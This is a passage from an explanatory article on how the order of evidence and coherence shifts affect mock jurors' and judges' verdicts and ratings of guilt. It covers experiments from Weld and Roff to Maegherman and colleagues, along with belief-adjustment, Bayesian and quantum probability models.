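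The third experiment varied a single fact. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies, and half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Of the second group, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% of the first. The groups also differed on whether the message was true and whether it had caused the bankruptcy. A known libeller is less likely to have told the truth, so ordinary inference could explain the difference over the message's truth. Holyoak and Simon tested this explanation, and statistical models in which Smith's history directly affected his credibility fitted the ratings worse than a model in which the effect spread through his motive and then the verdict.

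The cleanest test is whether Smith's character changed opinions on questions where it is logically irrelevant. On regulating speech online and on the newspaper comparison, the groups' ratings moved in the predicted direction, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.28 and p = 0.12). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a change on one point spreads to others, but weaker evidence that it spreads to logically unrelated points.

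The students also remembered their own change of mind poorly. When Holyoak and Simon asked them to recall their first ratings, those who had found for Smith recalled an average of −0.81, but the actual average was −0.34. A juror who misremembers in this way will find it hard to notice that a leaning has changed how they read the evidence.

### Before the decision, or after it

In the first experiment, almost all of the shift in how students rated the arguments happened before they decided the case. To test whether people reach a verdict by some other route and only then adjust their reasons to fit it, some students rated the arguments an extra time, after reading the case but before deciding. They had been told to wait because another judge was about to rule on a related case.

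However, these students had just stated a preliminary leaning, which might have committed them to it. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, ran the test again and asked half the students for their leaning only after they had rated the arguments, which made no difference. They then stopped asking students to read the case in order to decide it. Some students thought they had to memorise the case, others that someone would tell them more later, and others that they would have to explain the arguments to another student. The table gives the gap between the average ratings of students who eventually found for Quest and those who found for Smith.

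| What students were told while reading | Students | Gap before the case | Gap after reading | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before deciding | 50 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorise the arguments | 125 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Decide later, await more information, or pass the arguments on | 166 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In the last experiment the three instructions produced statistically indistinguishable shifts, and students who did not expect to decide anything shifted as much as those who did. The request to rate the arguments may have prompted the students to take sides, so the table doesn't prove that people take sides when they are only reading. Still, the result gives judges little reason to expect that telling jurors to keep an open mind until the end will prevent such shifts.

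Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, found the same pattern in a case that depended on complicated facts. The shifts stayed constant when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and when participants changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed to match. Simon (2004) concluded in the review *A Third View of the Black Box* that, in four areas of the trial, legal doctrine is based on a mistaken view of how people think, and that this leads to systematic errors.

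The shifts may not last. Engel and Glöckner (2014) note in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that other studies found they fade after some time. The jury has returned its verdict by then, so this does not help the defendant much.

### New evidence and the side in front

A coherence shift is a change in how a person rates evidence they have already seen. In *predecisional distortion*, a juror who leans towards one side reads a new item of evidence as more favourable to that side than it is. To detect this, a researcher needs to compare the ratings of people who have a leaning with the ratings of people who have none.

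Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, of Cornell University's business school, looked for this effect in mock jurors after Russo and other colleagues had found it in consumers comparing products. In their first experiment, they gave 126 students a packet on a mock civil case, with background facts, opening arguments and witnesses' written statements, and gave another 122 students similar material, according to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*. Students interpreted new evidence in favour of whichever side they were already leaning towards. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), a press release on the work, reports that prospective jurors did so too, which matters because the Quest experiments used only students.

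### Why the theory does not say which side order favours

Distortion seems to imply a primacy effect, because if the first evidence creates a leaning that affects how jurors read the rest, the side that goes first should gain. The small network can show this effect when the two witnesses are equally convincing, with outside support of 0.1 each. If the juror hears the eyewitness and settles before the friend testifies, "guilty" is at 0.72. After the friend testifies, the network settles again with "guilty" at 0.71, and her evidence reaches only 0.27, compared with 0.50 if heard alone. If she testifies first, "not guilty" wins by the same margin.

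But the same network can produce a recency effect. Suppose the juror has formed no view when the friend testifies, and their attention has moved on from the eyewitness, whose outside support has dropped to 0.05. The friend's testimony is still fresh and has outside support of 0.1. This is the first example with the sides swapped, so "not guilty" wins and the juror concludes that the man left town for some ordinary reason.

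The outcome depends on how settled the juror is when the later evidence arrives, and on how much extra weight that evidence gets for being recent. Constraint satisfaction doesn't determine either, so a researcher has to find out by experiment which matters more in a given setting.

### A direct test

Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, tested the two predictions against each other. The full details are in a preprint, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*. Participants, who were on average in their early to mid twenties, read online about Hans H., whose employer accused him of stealing €5,200 from the company safe. Only eight people could open the safe, and a technician was "at least 99%" sure he had seen Hans hurrying out of the office. But a manager had seen Hans in different clothes at a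 school across town, 46 minutes after someone last opened the safe. Participants could view each piece of evidence only once.

The first study had 221 participants. Some read the incriminating evidence first and the exculpating evidence last, and others read the two mixed together. The second study, with 332 participants, added a group who read the exculpating evidence first. In both studies, the researchers asked about half the participants to stop halfway, think about the case and say which verdict they leaned towards. If an early leaning changes how people read later evidence, stating one should shift the result towards primacy.

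Both studies found recency instead. In the first, people who read the exculpating evidence last put the probability of guilt lower than those who read mixed evidence, by about 12 percentage points if the researchers had not asked for a leaning and about 7 if they had. The difference in their verdicts could have been chance. In the second, among participants who were not asked for a leaning, about 28% convicted when the exculpating evidence came last, 41% when the evidence was mixed and 55% when the incriminating evidence came last. The figures for those who did state a leaning show how far people moved:

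| Evidence read first | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 61% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| Exculpating | 12% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict at the halfway point was the least likely to do so at the end. Engel and colleagues say that participants corrected for the bias in what they had read first, and tell lawmakers not to worry about provisional judgments. Anyone should move towards acquittal after reading the defence's evidence, but a proper correction would have left the three groups equally likely to convict, and these participants overshot. An earlier calculation with Bayes' rule put the probability of guilt above 99.9%, so the extra weight people gave the exculpating evidence when it came last took them further from the calculated answer.

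The results count against the usual prediction from coherence-based models, that people form an early interpretation and then read later evidence to fit it. Coherence shifts still occurred. Participants in both studies rated the evidence before and after the case, and their ratings moved towards the verdict by 4% to 5% of the scale. The shifts were about the same size whatever the order, and they did not explain the effect of order on judgments. Engel and colleagues suggest that the models may need to give more weight to recency.

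The halfway question gives only weak evidence about whether a leaning changes how people read later evidence. Stating a leaning made no reliable difference to the effect of order, but the experiment could not have detected a moderate one. In each comparison, stating a leaning moved the effect of order on the probability of guilt by an estimated 4 points or so towards primacy, with a margin of roughly 14 points either way. That range includes no effect as well as one large enough to cancel most or all of the recency. Also, people who did not state a leaning may well have had one. If leanings form by themselves, asking for one should make little difference, and Simon and colleagues had already found that asking did not change the size of the shift they measured.

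Among people who read the evidence in the same order, those who leaned towards guilt halfway through gave guilt a final probability 24 points higher than those who did not. Their leaning may have distorted how they read the second half of the evidence, or they may have been readier to believe accusations throughout. Engel and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they did not ask participants to rate each new item as it arrived.

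## How beliefs move as each item of evidence arrives

If jurors judged the case after every item of evidence, researchers could see how far each item had moved them. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a formula for these movements, the *belief-adjustment model*, which is a precise version of Lopes's meter. A juror's current belief in guilt is the *anchor*, and each new item shifts that belief up or down by an *adjustment*.

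### Anchor and adjustment

Belief in guilt runs from 0 to 1, and the strength of an item runs from −1 (strongly against guilt) to 1 (strongly for it). After each item:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the item − reference point)

A juror who treats each item simply as evidence for or against guilt has a reference point of 0. The weight depends on what the juror already believes:

- for an item that favours guilt, weight = β × (1 − old belief)
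- for an item that favours innocence, weight = α × old belief

α is the juror's sensitivity to evidence against guilt, and β is the juror's sensitivity to evidence for it. Both range from 0 (the juror ignores the evidence) to 1 (full sensitivity). The weights produce a *contrast effect*, in which the surer a juror is of guilt, the more a given defence item lowers that belief and the less a given prosecution item raises it.

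Suppose a fully sensitive juror starts at 0.5 and hears one item of strength 0.6 and one of strength −0.6. If the incriminating item comes first, belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to 0.8. The exculpating item now has a weight of 0.8, so it lowers belief by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, then innocence | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
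| Innocence, then guilt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The juror ends up favouring whichever side went last. The final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of α, β and the sizes of the two items, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. If both items favour guilt, order makes no difference, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. Removing 60% and then 30% leaves the same doubt as removing 30% and then 60%.

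Experiments that ask for a judgment after each item have largely supported this. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that conflicting evidence produced recency, and that the effect was larger when the items were further apart in strength, as the formula implies. Training did not remove it. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996) reports that experience did not remove it either. In that study, 40 students played a naval captain who had to decide whether an approaching plane was hostile, using its route and its reply to a radio warning. After 50 rounds with feedback, the students had learned most of the true frequencies. They then rated a plane that was off the commercial routes but identified itself as a commercial flight, and thought it friendlier if they learned of its reply last.

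An experiment on 315 physicians, described in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012), allows a rough check on the contrast effect. The physicians estimated the probability that a patient had an infection, starting at an average of 0.67. Those who saw her history and physical examination first went up to 0.78, then down to 0.51 after the laboratory results. Those who saw the laboratory results first went down to 0.44, then up to 0.59. The laboratory results lowered the estimate by about 34% in both orders, almost exactly as the model requires. The history and examination fit the model less well, because they closed a third of the gap between the estimate and 1 when they came first but only about a quarter when they came second. The final estimate in that second order was therefore 0.59, where the model gives 0.63.

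The reference point need not be 0. Someone who reads each item as an estimate of the answer uses their current belief as the reference point, so a juror whose belief in guilt is 0.8 will lower it slightly on hearing evidence worth 0.7, even though that evidence is incriminating. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which the reference point is the minimum strength the juror expects of the evidence, a standard that McKenzie and his co-authors proposed. If a juror expects at least 0.2 from a defence and gets 0.1, their belief in innocence falls from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.45.

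### One judgment at the end

A juror in court normally gives no judgment until all the evidence is in. For this *end-of-sequence response*, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a single adjustment:

final belief = starting belief + weight × (combined strength of all the items − reference point)

If the combined strength is a plain average, 0.6 and −0.6 cancel, and the juror stays at 0.5 in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn expected early items to dominate, a primacy effect, when the items are few and simple. With invented weights of 60% for the first item and 40% for the second, the juror ends at 0.56 when the evidence of guilt comes first and 0.44 when it comes last.

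Complex items change the prediction, because people can't hold them all in mind and combine them at the end. They fall back on updating their belief item by item, even though nobody has asked them to, and recency returns. In a long series, whatever the response, Hogarth and Einhorn expected a pull towards primacy, since people tire and each new item becomes a smaller part of what they know. For evidence that conflicts, the predictions are:

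| | A judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

A trial is hard to place in this table. Its items are certainly complex, but the model has no rule for what counts as one item. A trial with eight witnesses is a short series if each witness is one item, and a long one if each statement is. The model predicts recency for the short series and a pull towards primacy for the long one.

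### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

In the worked example, the incriminating item heard first raises belief in guilt from 0.5 to 0.8, which multiplies the odds of guilt by 4. The exculpating item heard first lowers belief to 0.2, which divides the odds by 4. A Bayesian juror who gave the items these likelihood ratios would finish at 0.5 in either order, because 4 × 1/4 = 1. In the belief-adjustment model, the same exculpating item divides the odds by 8.5 when it comes second, only because belief is then 0.8 instead of 0.5.

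The two rules are furthest apart when a juror is nearly certain. After hearing the exculpating item, a Bayesian juror who was 99% sure of guilt drops to 96%, while one who follows the belief-adjustment formula drops to 40%. Taken literally, the contrast effect implies that the most certain jurors are the easiest to sway, which is hard to believe when their certainty rests on a large body of evidence. The decline in sensitivity over a long series of evidence is one way to weaken this implication.

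A smaller departure from Bayes' rule is enough to produce recency. In *base-rate neglect*, people give too little weight to what they believed before the new item arrived. Suppose a juror raises the old odds to the power 0.8 before multiplying by each new ratio. After the ratios of 4 and 1/4, the juror ends at 43% if the incriminating item came first and 57% if it came last. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs* explains that someone who overrates or underrates every new item by the same weight still reaches the same belief in any order.

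A rational juror can still show an order effect when the order is informative, as it is when a defendant testifies after the other defence witnesses. The latest test result often supersedes an earlier one, and a lawyer may hide a weak witness in the middle. Participants in an experiment usually don't know that the researcher shuffled the evidence, so they may reasonably read something into its order. A juror who knows their memory of the first week is poor may also be right to rely on it less. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, object that adding order to Bayes' rule is an after-the-fact repair, because it doesn't predict when to expect primacy, recency or neither. The objection is fair when the only evidence that the order was informative is the order effect itself. It is weaker when someone can say beforehand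 what a position means, as with a repeated laboratory test.

### Stories at the end, a meter along the way

In Experiments 2 and 3 of their 1992 article, Pennington and Hastie compared the story model with anchoring and adjustment by varying when mock jurors gave their judgments. When jurors gave one global judgment at the end of the case, their judgments followed the story model, and neither Bayes' rule nor an anchor-and-adjust formula described them well. Anchoring and adjustment did describe the judgments of jurors who gave one after each block of evidence. Wojciechowski and colleagues note in their account of the article that jurors who waited until the end were also more confident.

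The simplest reading is that each theory is right about a different task. People who must give a number after every witness keep a running estimate, while people who don't have to can wait to combine the evidence until a story takes shape. Asking for ratings to track how beliefs change may therefore cause the step-by-step updating that researchers observe. For the same reason, recency effects in these experiments are weak evidence about jurors in court, who aren't asked for ratings.

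Hogarth and Einhorn's claim about complex evidence remains a problem, since it implies that jurors update item by item whether or not anyone asks them to. Qiao and Lagnado tested this directly in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose conviction for murdering her two baby sons was overturned on appeal in 2003. Each side had four items of evidence. In the first study, with 159 participants, about half gave judgments after every item and the rest only after each side's complete set. Half of each group heard the defence first.

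Participants who judged the evidence item by item gave an average final probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Their verdicts also differed by order. Those who judged it one set at a time showed no reliable order effect. In the second study, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's all at once. The gap shrank to about 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that the recency effect came from processing the last evidence step by step, and that people did not do this spontaneously.

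There is good evidence that order affects people less when they judge in larger blocks, but the claim that it then has no effect is less secure. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the 5-point gap in the second study is compatible with a true effect anywhere from zero to about 15 points. Engel and colleagues had found clear recency in people who gave no judgment until the end, as Hogarth and Einhorn would predict for complex evidence. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their nine-minute task may have been too easy to make people process the evidence item by item. If so, a real trial might still make jurors process it that way.

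They also compared each judgment with the one Bayes' rule would give, based on the participant's previous belief and the participant's own estimates of how probable the new evidence was if the defendant was guilty and if not. The item-by-item judgments did not differ reliably from these predictions at any single stage. Yet these participants showed recency, which Bayes' rule cannot produce if each item's likelihood ratio is the same whenever it arrives. Either their estimates of an item's strength depended on when it arrived, or small departures from the predictions added up across stages. Either is possible, since the judgments did differ reliably from the predictions when the stages were pooled.

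People who judged the second set of evidence all at once departed from Bayes' rule more clearly when it came from the defence. In the first study, those who judged the defence's set this way put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, though their own estimates implied 63%. In the second study, the figures were 55% and 70%. They may have found it hard to say how probable four items were together, or they may have dropped prosecution evidence that no longer fitted their story.

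### Do judges and lawyers do better?

Most of these participants had no legal training, but Wojciechowski and colleagues recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. Everyone read summaries of the same six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers varied which part a participant read first. In half the cases, they also asked for a rating after the first part.

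All four groups leaned towards whatever they had read last. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the two orders was 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but groups of 18 and 22 are too small to tell whether the gap between attorneys and lay people is real. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the recency effect, but it may reduce it.

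The extra rating tested for an *evaluation bias*, in which rating the first of two opposed pieces of information shifts a person's final judgment further toward the second. A judge who rates the suspect's guilt after the incriminating part and then reads the exonerating part should therefore give a lower final rating of guilt than a judge who reads both parts without stopping. The ratings followed this pattern overall. The effect looked weaker in some groups, but the differences between groups were not reliable.

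The participants worked at home from booklets, so nobody could check that they had read the parts in order. The first author, an attorney, had recruited the professionals through his own network. But both effects appeared again when the researchers ran the study on psychology students under supervision. When the students came back three weeks later to rate lightly disguised versions of the same cases, the order effect was still there but the evaluation bias was not, possibly because many of them recognised the cases.

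Asking for a judgment midway does not always favour the later evidence. It made no reliable difference in the experiments by Engel and colleagues. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), as summarised by Wojciechowski and colleagues, found that the more often people judged guilt or innocence, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. The form of the question might explain some of this, because choosing a side may commit a person more firmly than marking a point on a scale, which is what the Polish participants did. But Qiao and Lagnado asked for both a verdict and a probability at every stage and found recency, so the form of the question can't be the whole explanation.

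### Quantum models of order

The prediction of an evaluation bias came from *quantum probability*, which uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics without the physics. It represents a juror's state of mind as an arrow of length 1, and "guilty" and "innocent" as two directions at right angles. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the direction for that answer. Evidence rotates the arrow, and giving an answer makes it jump to that answer's direction.

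Suppose the arrow lies 20 degrees from "guilty", on the side away from "innocent", so the probability of guilt is 88%. Defence evidence then rotates it 50 degrees towards "innocent", leaving it 30 degrees past "guilty", where the probability of innocence is 25%. If the juror had first answered "guilty", the arrow would have jumped to that direction, and the same rotation would have made the probability of innocence 59%. Answering the first question therefore increases the effect of the later evidence.

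Order effects arise in a similar way. The models treat some pieces of information as *incompatible*, meaning that a person cannot consider them from a single point of view. A physician who has been thinking about the patient's history has to change perspective to think about the laboratory results, and the change disturbs the earlier belief. The order of the evidence therefore affects the final belief, just as turning a book sideways and then tipping it forward leaves it in a different position from doing the reverse. According to *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, such a model fitted the judgments of 291 mock jurors better than two earlier models of order effects with the same number of parameters.

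A good fit does not establish that minds work like this, and the geometry can produce very different results. If the arrow in the example had started 20 degrees from "guilty" on the near side, the probability of innocence would have been 88% without the question and 59% after the answer "guilty", the opposite of an evaluation bias. Wojciechowski and colleagues call their diagram of the process a caricature and note that a full model needs many more details. They also checked whether cases with a large order effect had a large evaluation bias, which would suggest a common cause. The correlation was 0.84, but it rested on six cases and was no longer significant when they measured the order effect across all the ratings.

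Ordinary probability may also explain some order effects. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) derives order effects in people's answers to pairs of questions from a Bayesian model with fewer parameters than its quantum counterpart. The model's only psychological assumption is that respondents already believe the two questions are related.

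## What experiments on the order of evidence have found

Constraint satisfaction and the belief-adjustment model each allow either primacy or recency, so only experiments can show which effect trials tend to produce. For decades, psychologists expected primacy.

### The law of primacy

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a document supporting one side of a controversial issue, then one supporting the other. Whichever side they read first influenced them more, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". Solomon Asch found something similar in 1946 when he gave two groups the same list of personality traits in different orders. People who read the good traits first gave less importance to the bad ones that followed.

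Lawson accepted in his 1968 review that primacy occurs only under certain conditions. He still predicted "with a reasonably high degree of confidence" that primacy effects influence jurors' decisions, as Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) recounts. He worried particularly about criminal trials, where the prosecution makes both the first opening statement and the last closing argument. He also described a study in which a warning about first impressions somewhat reduced the effect.

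Lawson was extrapolating from research on persuasion in general. Some experiments with trial evidence had already suggested the opposite. In 1938 Weld and Roff read out eleven witness statements from a real trial and asked listeners to rate the defendant's guilt on a nine-point scale after each one. Of 50 listeners, 33 thought the defendant guilty after hearing only the charge. Weld and Roff tried four orders of witnesses, and according to *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making* (Enescu and Kuhn, 2012), the last statements influenced people most, whichever side they helped. Qiao and Lagnado cite a 1959 experiment by Anderson with the same result. Both experiments asked for repeated judgments, which encourages people to give later evidence more weight.

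Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied the order of the two sides and the order of the material within each side's case. Two people played the opposing parties and presented their arguments aloud, and the later arguments were more convincing. Thibaut and Walker went on to claim that recency effects pervade criminal trials.

One possible reason for the conflict with Asch's findings is that his lists described a person's character, which people take to be stable, whereas a trial is mostly about what happened on one occasion. Enescu and Kuhn suggest that early information about character loses its influence when people explain an act by the situation. If they are right, primacy should be more likely in trials that depend on what sort of person the defendant is.

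### Primacy in a mock trial, and what a night's sleep did to it

D. C. Pennington's 1982 experiment tested Thibaut and Walker's claim in a more realistic trial setting, using a rape case, and found a primacy effect. Mock jurors returned the most guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first and gave their most incriminating testimony first. They acquitted more often when the strongest defence witnesses came first, immediately followed by the prosecution's, than in the opposite order.

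As Enescu and Kuhn describe the experiment, an overnight recess between the two sides reversed the effect, and the side that came second gained. Pennington attributed this to jurors remembering the first side's arguments less well than the second's by then. The primacy effect may therefore have depended on jurors hearing the whole case in one sitting, which rarely happens in a serious trial.

Qiao and Lagnado list two more primacy findings. Tetlock (1983) found a primacy effect when evidence suggesting guilt came first, and Wells and colleagues (1985) found that mock jurors were more likely to acquit if the defence presented its case early.

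Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found both primacy and recency by varying when participants judged guilt and whether they received background information. According to *Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2022), participants who rated the probability of guilt after each witness statement showed recency. Those who rated it once, after reading all the statements, showed recency if they had received background information and primacy if they had not.

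Kerstholt and Jackson argued that people without background information use the first evidence as a frame for interpreting the rest. People who already have a frame presumably rely less on the first witness for one. Jurors have usually heard the charge and at least one opening statement before any witness speaks, so their situation is closer to the version with background information, which produced recency.

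### Moving one witness to the end

In *Finishing strong*, Costabile and Klein (2005) reported four studies with verdicts as the main measure. Mock jurors convicted more often when a critical piece of incriminating evidence came from the last witness than when it came from the first. Unlike Pennington, they found recency without any break in the trial. Participants tended to choose the verdict that fitted the evidence they remembered best. Costabile and Klein proposed that people put off evaluating the evidence until someone asks for a decision, then rely on whatever comes to mind most easily.

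Most of these participants were mock jurors, but Enescu and Kuhn wanted to know whether judges do the same. An earlier version of their experiment, with 535 people at the University of Lausanne, had given encouraging results. In November 2006 they mailed a 20-minute film of a mock trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. The defendant was a driver who had allegedly injured a motorcyclist and failed to do his duty after the accident. A forensic expert testified that paint from his car very probably matched paint on the motorcycle. A friend of the defendant said that they had been at breakfast together. An eyewitness, a teacher who did not know the defendant, said that the car in the accident was a different colour from the defendant's.

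Enescu and Kuhn made six versions of the film, one for each possible order of the three witnesses. Only 11% of the judges they asked replied, 208 in all, and 48% of those were lay judges without legal training. Between 24 and 42 judges saw each version. Enescu and Kuhn report that judges convicted significantly less often when the teacher testified last.

The judges' ratings of how strongly each witness incriminated or exculpated the driver did not explain this effect. The teacher's testimony influenced the verdict more when it came last, though the judges did not rate it much more highly. In every version, the defendant spoke after the final witness and repeated his alibi, so the effect did not depend on the testimony being the last thing the judges heard.

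The low response rate biases the comparison only if the six versions attracted replies from different kinds of judges. A bigger weakness is that all the judges in a court received the same version, to stop colleagues from discovering that there were others. Judges in one court may share habits, so some of the difference between versions could be a difference between courts. The effect also concerns only one witness, and the 77 judges who saw that witness testify last are a small group to support a claim about judges in general.

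### Strong and weak evidence at the end

Schweitzer and Nuñez (2021), in *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, tested whether recency depends on how much the last item proves. In their first three studies, participants read a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. In two of these studies, the fingerprints and a videotaped confession were strong, while the DNA and an eyewitness were weak. In the third, the DNA was strong and the fingerprints were weak. This swap matters because people may trust some kinds of evidence more than others, regardless of the details.

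Participants convicted more often when the last piece of evidence was strong than when it was weak. A fourth study used a different case and six pieces of evidence, partly to test again for a primacy effect, and again found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

The contrast effect does not explain this result if the weak items also pointed towards guilt, as the design suggests, because order then makes no difference in the belief-adjustment model. The result does fit the version in which people read each item as an estimate of the answer. Suppose a fully sensitive juror starts at 0.5 and hears a strong item worth 0.9 and a weak one worth 0.6:

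- strong first: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.70, then 0.70 + 0.70 × (0.6 − 0.70) = 0.63
- weak first: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55, then 0.55 + 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.55) = 0.71

Costabile and Klein's explanation also fits, since jurors who rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily will convict more readily if that evidence is a confession. Both theories imply that a lawyer should avoid finishing on a weak witness.

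### Ratings that moved and convictions that did not

Maegherman and colleagues expected a primacy effect, in which students would hold on to their early beliefs and play down conflicting evidence to relieve the unpleasant tension it produces (cognitive dissonance). Their participants were 407 law students, mostly recruited through Maastricht University, who read online about a taxi driver shot dead in his car. Police had arrested a man with a history of violence whom they had seen running nearby.

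Each student then received four items: an eyewitness line-up, a hair comparison, a shoeprint comparison and security-camera footage. Every item existed in an incriminating version and an exonerating version. For the line-up, the witness either confidently picked out the suspect or was confident that the culprit was not there. The students rated the likelihood of guilt from 0 to 100 and said whether they would convict, first after reading the case and again after each pair of items. Four groups received two incriminating and two exonerating items in different orders, and their average ratings were as follows:

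| Order of the four items | Before the evidence | After two items | After four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating, exonerating, incriminating, incriminating | 48.0 | 27.0 | 52.5 |
| Incriminating, incriminating, exonerating, exonerating | 46.4 | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Exonerating, incriminating, exonerating, incriminating | 47.6 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Incriminating, exonerating, incriminating, exonerating | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.7 |

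The first two rows show a recency effect. Students who read the incriminating pair last ended about 10 points higher than those who read it first (p = 0.014).

Maegherman and colleagues combined the two alternating groups and found no reliable difference between the combined group and either of the others. They concluded that the alternating order of a Dutch trial should not affect how judges see the evidence. But the two alternating groups, which together averaged about 49, differed by 12 points. Both groups that finished on an exonerating item ended near 42, and both that finished on an incriminating item ended between 52 and 55. With about 70 students in each group, that pattern is unlikely to be chance. Alternating the evidence does not seem to have removed the recency effect, and the final item may matter more than which side's block of evidence comes last.

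The order made no reliable difference to convictions (p = 0.46). Maegherman and colleagues suggest that the recency effect was too weak to change a decision, and so may have little practical importance. They may be right, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a real effect on convictions. If students convicted when they rated the likelihood of guilt above 70, and the ratings followed a bell curve, the averages and spreads of the first two groups would produce conviction rates of about 21% and 13%. That gap would matter a great deal to defendants, but groups of 70 students are too small to distinguish it from chance. With a threshold of 90, the expected gap would be only about two percentage points.

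The students do not seem to have noticed the effect. Afterwards they rated how important each item had been to their decision, and the ratings did not depend on the order of the items. They reported little dissonance, and those who reported more were no more reluctant to change their minds.

Karene Saad found a similar split between verdicts and ratings in a thesis on a mock stabbing case with 224 participants. The strength of the prosecution's arguments affected verdicts, while the order of those arguments affected ratings of culpability among people who scored low on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

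### Which effect prevails

The table puts the experiments in order of date.

| Year | Study | What people heard or read | Direction | What the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Weld and Roff | Eleven witness statements from a real trial | Recency | Ratings of guilt |
| 1972 | Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli | Two sides' spoken arguments | Recency | Which arguments convinced people |
| 1982 | D. C. Pennington | A mock rape trial | Primacy, or recency after an overnight recess | Verdicts |
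| 1998 | Kerstholt and Jackson | Witness statements | Recency, or primacy with one rating and no background | Ratings of guilt |
| 2005 | Costabile and Klein | Trials with one critical witness first or last | Recency | Verdicts |
| 2012 | Enescu and Kuhn | A 20-minute film with three witnesses | Recency, for one defence witness | Verdicts |
| 2021 | Schweitzer and Nuñez | Written trials with four or six items | Recency, when the last item was strong | Verdicts |
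| 2022 | Maegherman and colleagues | A written murder case with four items | Recency | Ratings of guilt, with no reliable change in verdicts |

The experiments by Engel and colleagues and by Wojciechowski and colleagues also found recency effects, as did Qiao and Lagnado's when people judged the evidence item by item.

There seems to be no meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of all the studies on a question) for the order of evidence. Maegherman and colleagues cite none, and later papers summarise the field by listing studies. Christoph Engel's *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022) is a narrative survey of the experimental evidence on judges, without a pooled estimate. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) comes closest to a tally, listing one paper that found primacy, eight that found recency and one that found both.

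The eight-to-one count isn't decisive, because it omits the primacy findings by Tetlock and by Wells and colleagues and gives small studies the same weight as large ones. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an experiment in which order made no difference. Still, the recent papers are consistent. Several were designed to find primacy or to test for it directly but found recency instead, so researchers' expectations are a less likely explanation for those results.

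The order of evidence has a moderate effect on ratings of guilt. In the recent experiments that found recency, average ratings under opposite orders usually differed by about 10 to 20 points out of 100. Order also affected verdicts in half of the studies in the table, but an experiment needs a much larger sample to detect an effect on verdicts than on ratings.

### Why later evidence usually weighs more

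Qiao and Lagnado's experiment showed that response mode explains some of the pattern. It can't explain all of it, because Costabile and Klein, and Charman and colleagues (2016), found recency effects in people who gave one judgment at the end. The Swiss judges also gave their judgments after the film was over.

Memory is a good explanation for the effect of Pennington's recess and for Costabile and Klein's results. In another experiment, 160 undergraduates read excerpts from a jury trial with either the prosecution or the defence first, and both their opinions and recall favoured the later side. But inserting material from another trial did not change the size of the effect, possibly because the material was too short to cause much forgetting.

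Forgetting is a much less plausible explanation for the Maastricht results. The students read only four short items, and recency was already present in the alternating groups after two, so the cause must lie in how people combine the items. The contrast effect is one candidate. When the incriminating pair came first, it closed 46% of the gap between the students' average rating and 100. When the exonerating pair came first, it lowered the average by 44%. If each pair had done the same when it came second, as the belief-adjustment formula requires, the final ratings would have been about 61 with the incriminating pair last and 40 with it first. If each pair had multiplied the odds by the same amount in either position, as under Bayes' rule, the ratings would have been about 51 and 50. The actual ratings were 52.5 and 42.3, so the difference between the two orders was about half what the formula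 predicts. These are averages, and individual students may not have followed either rule, but on this evidence the contrast effect is real and weaker than the simplest version of the model suggests.

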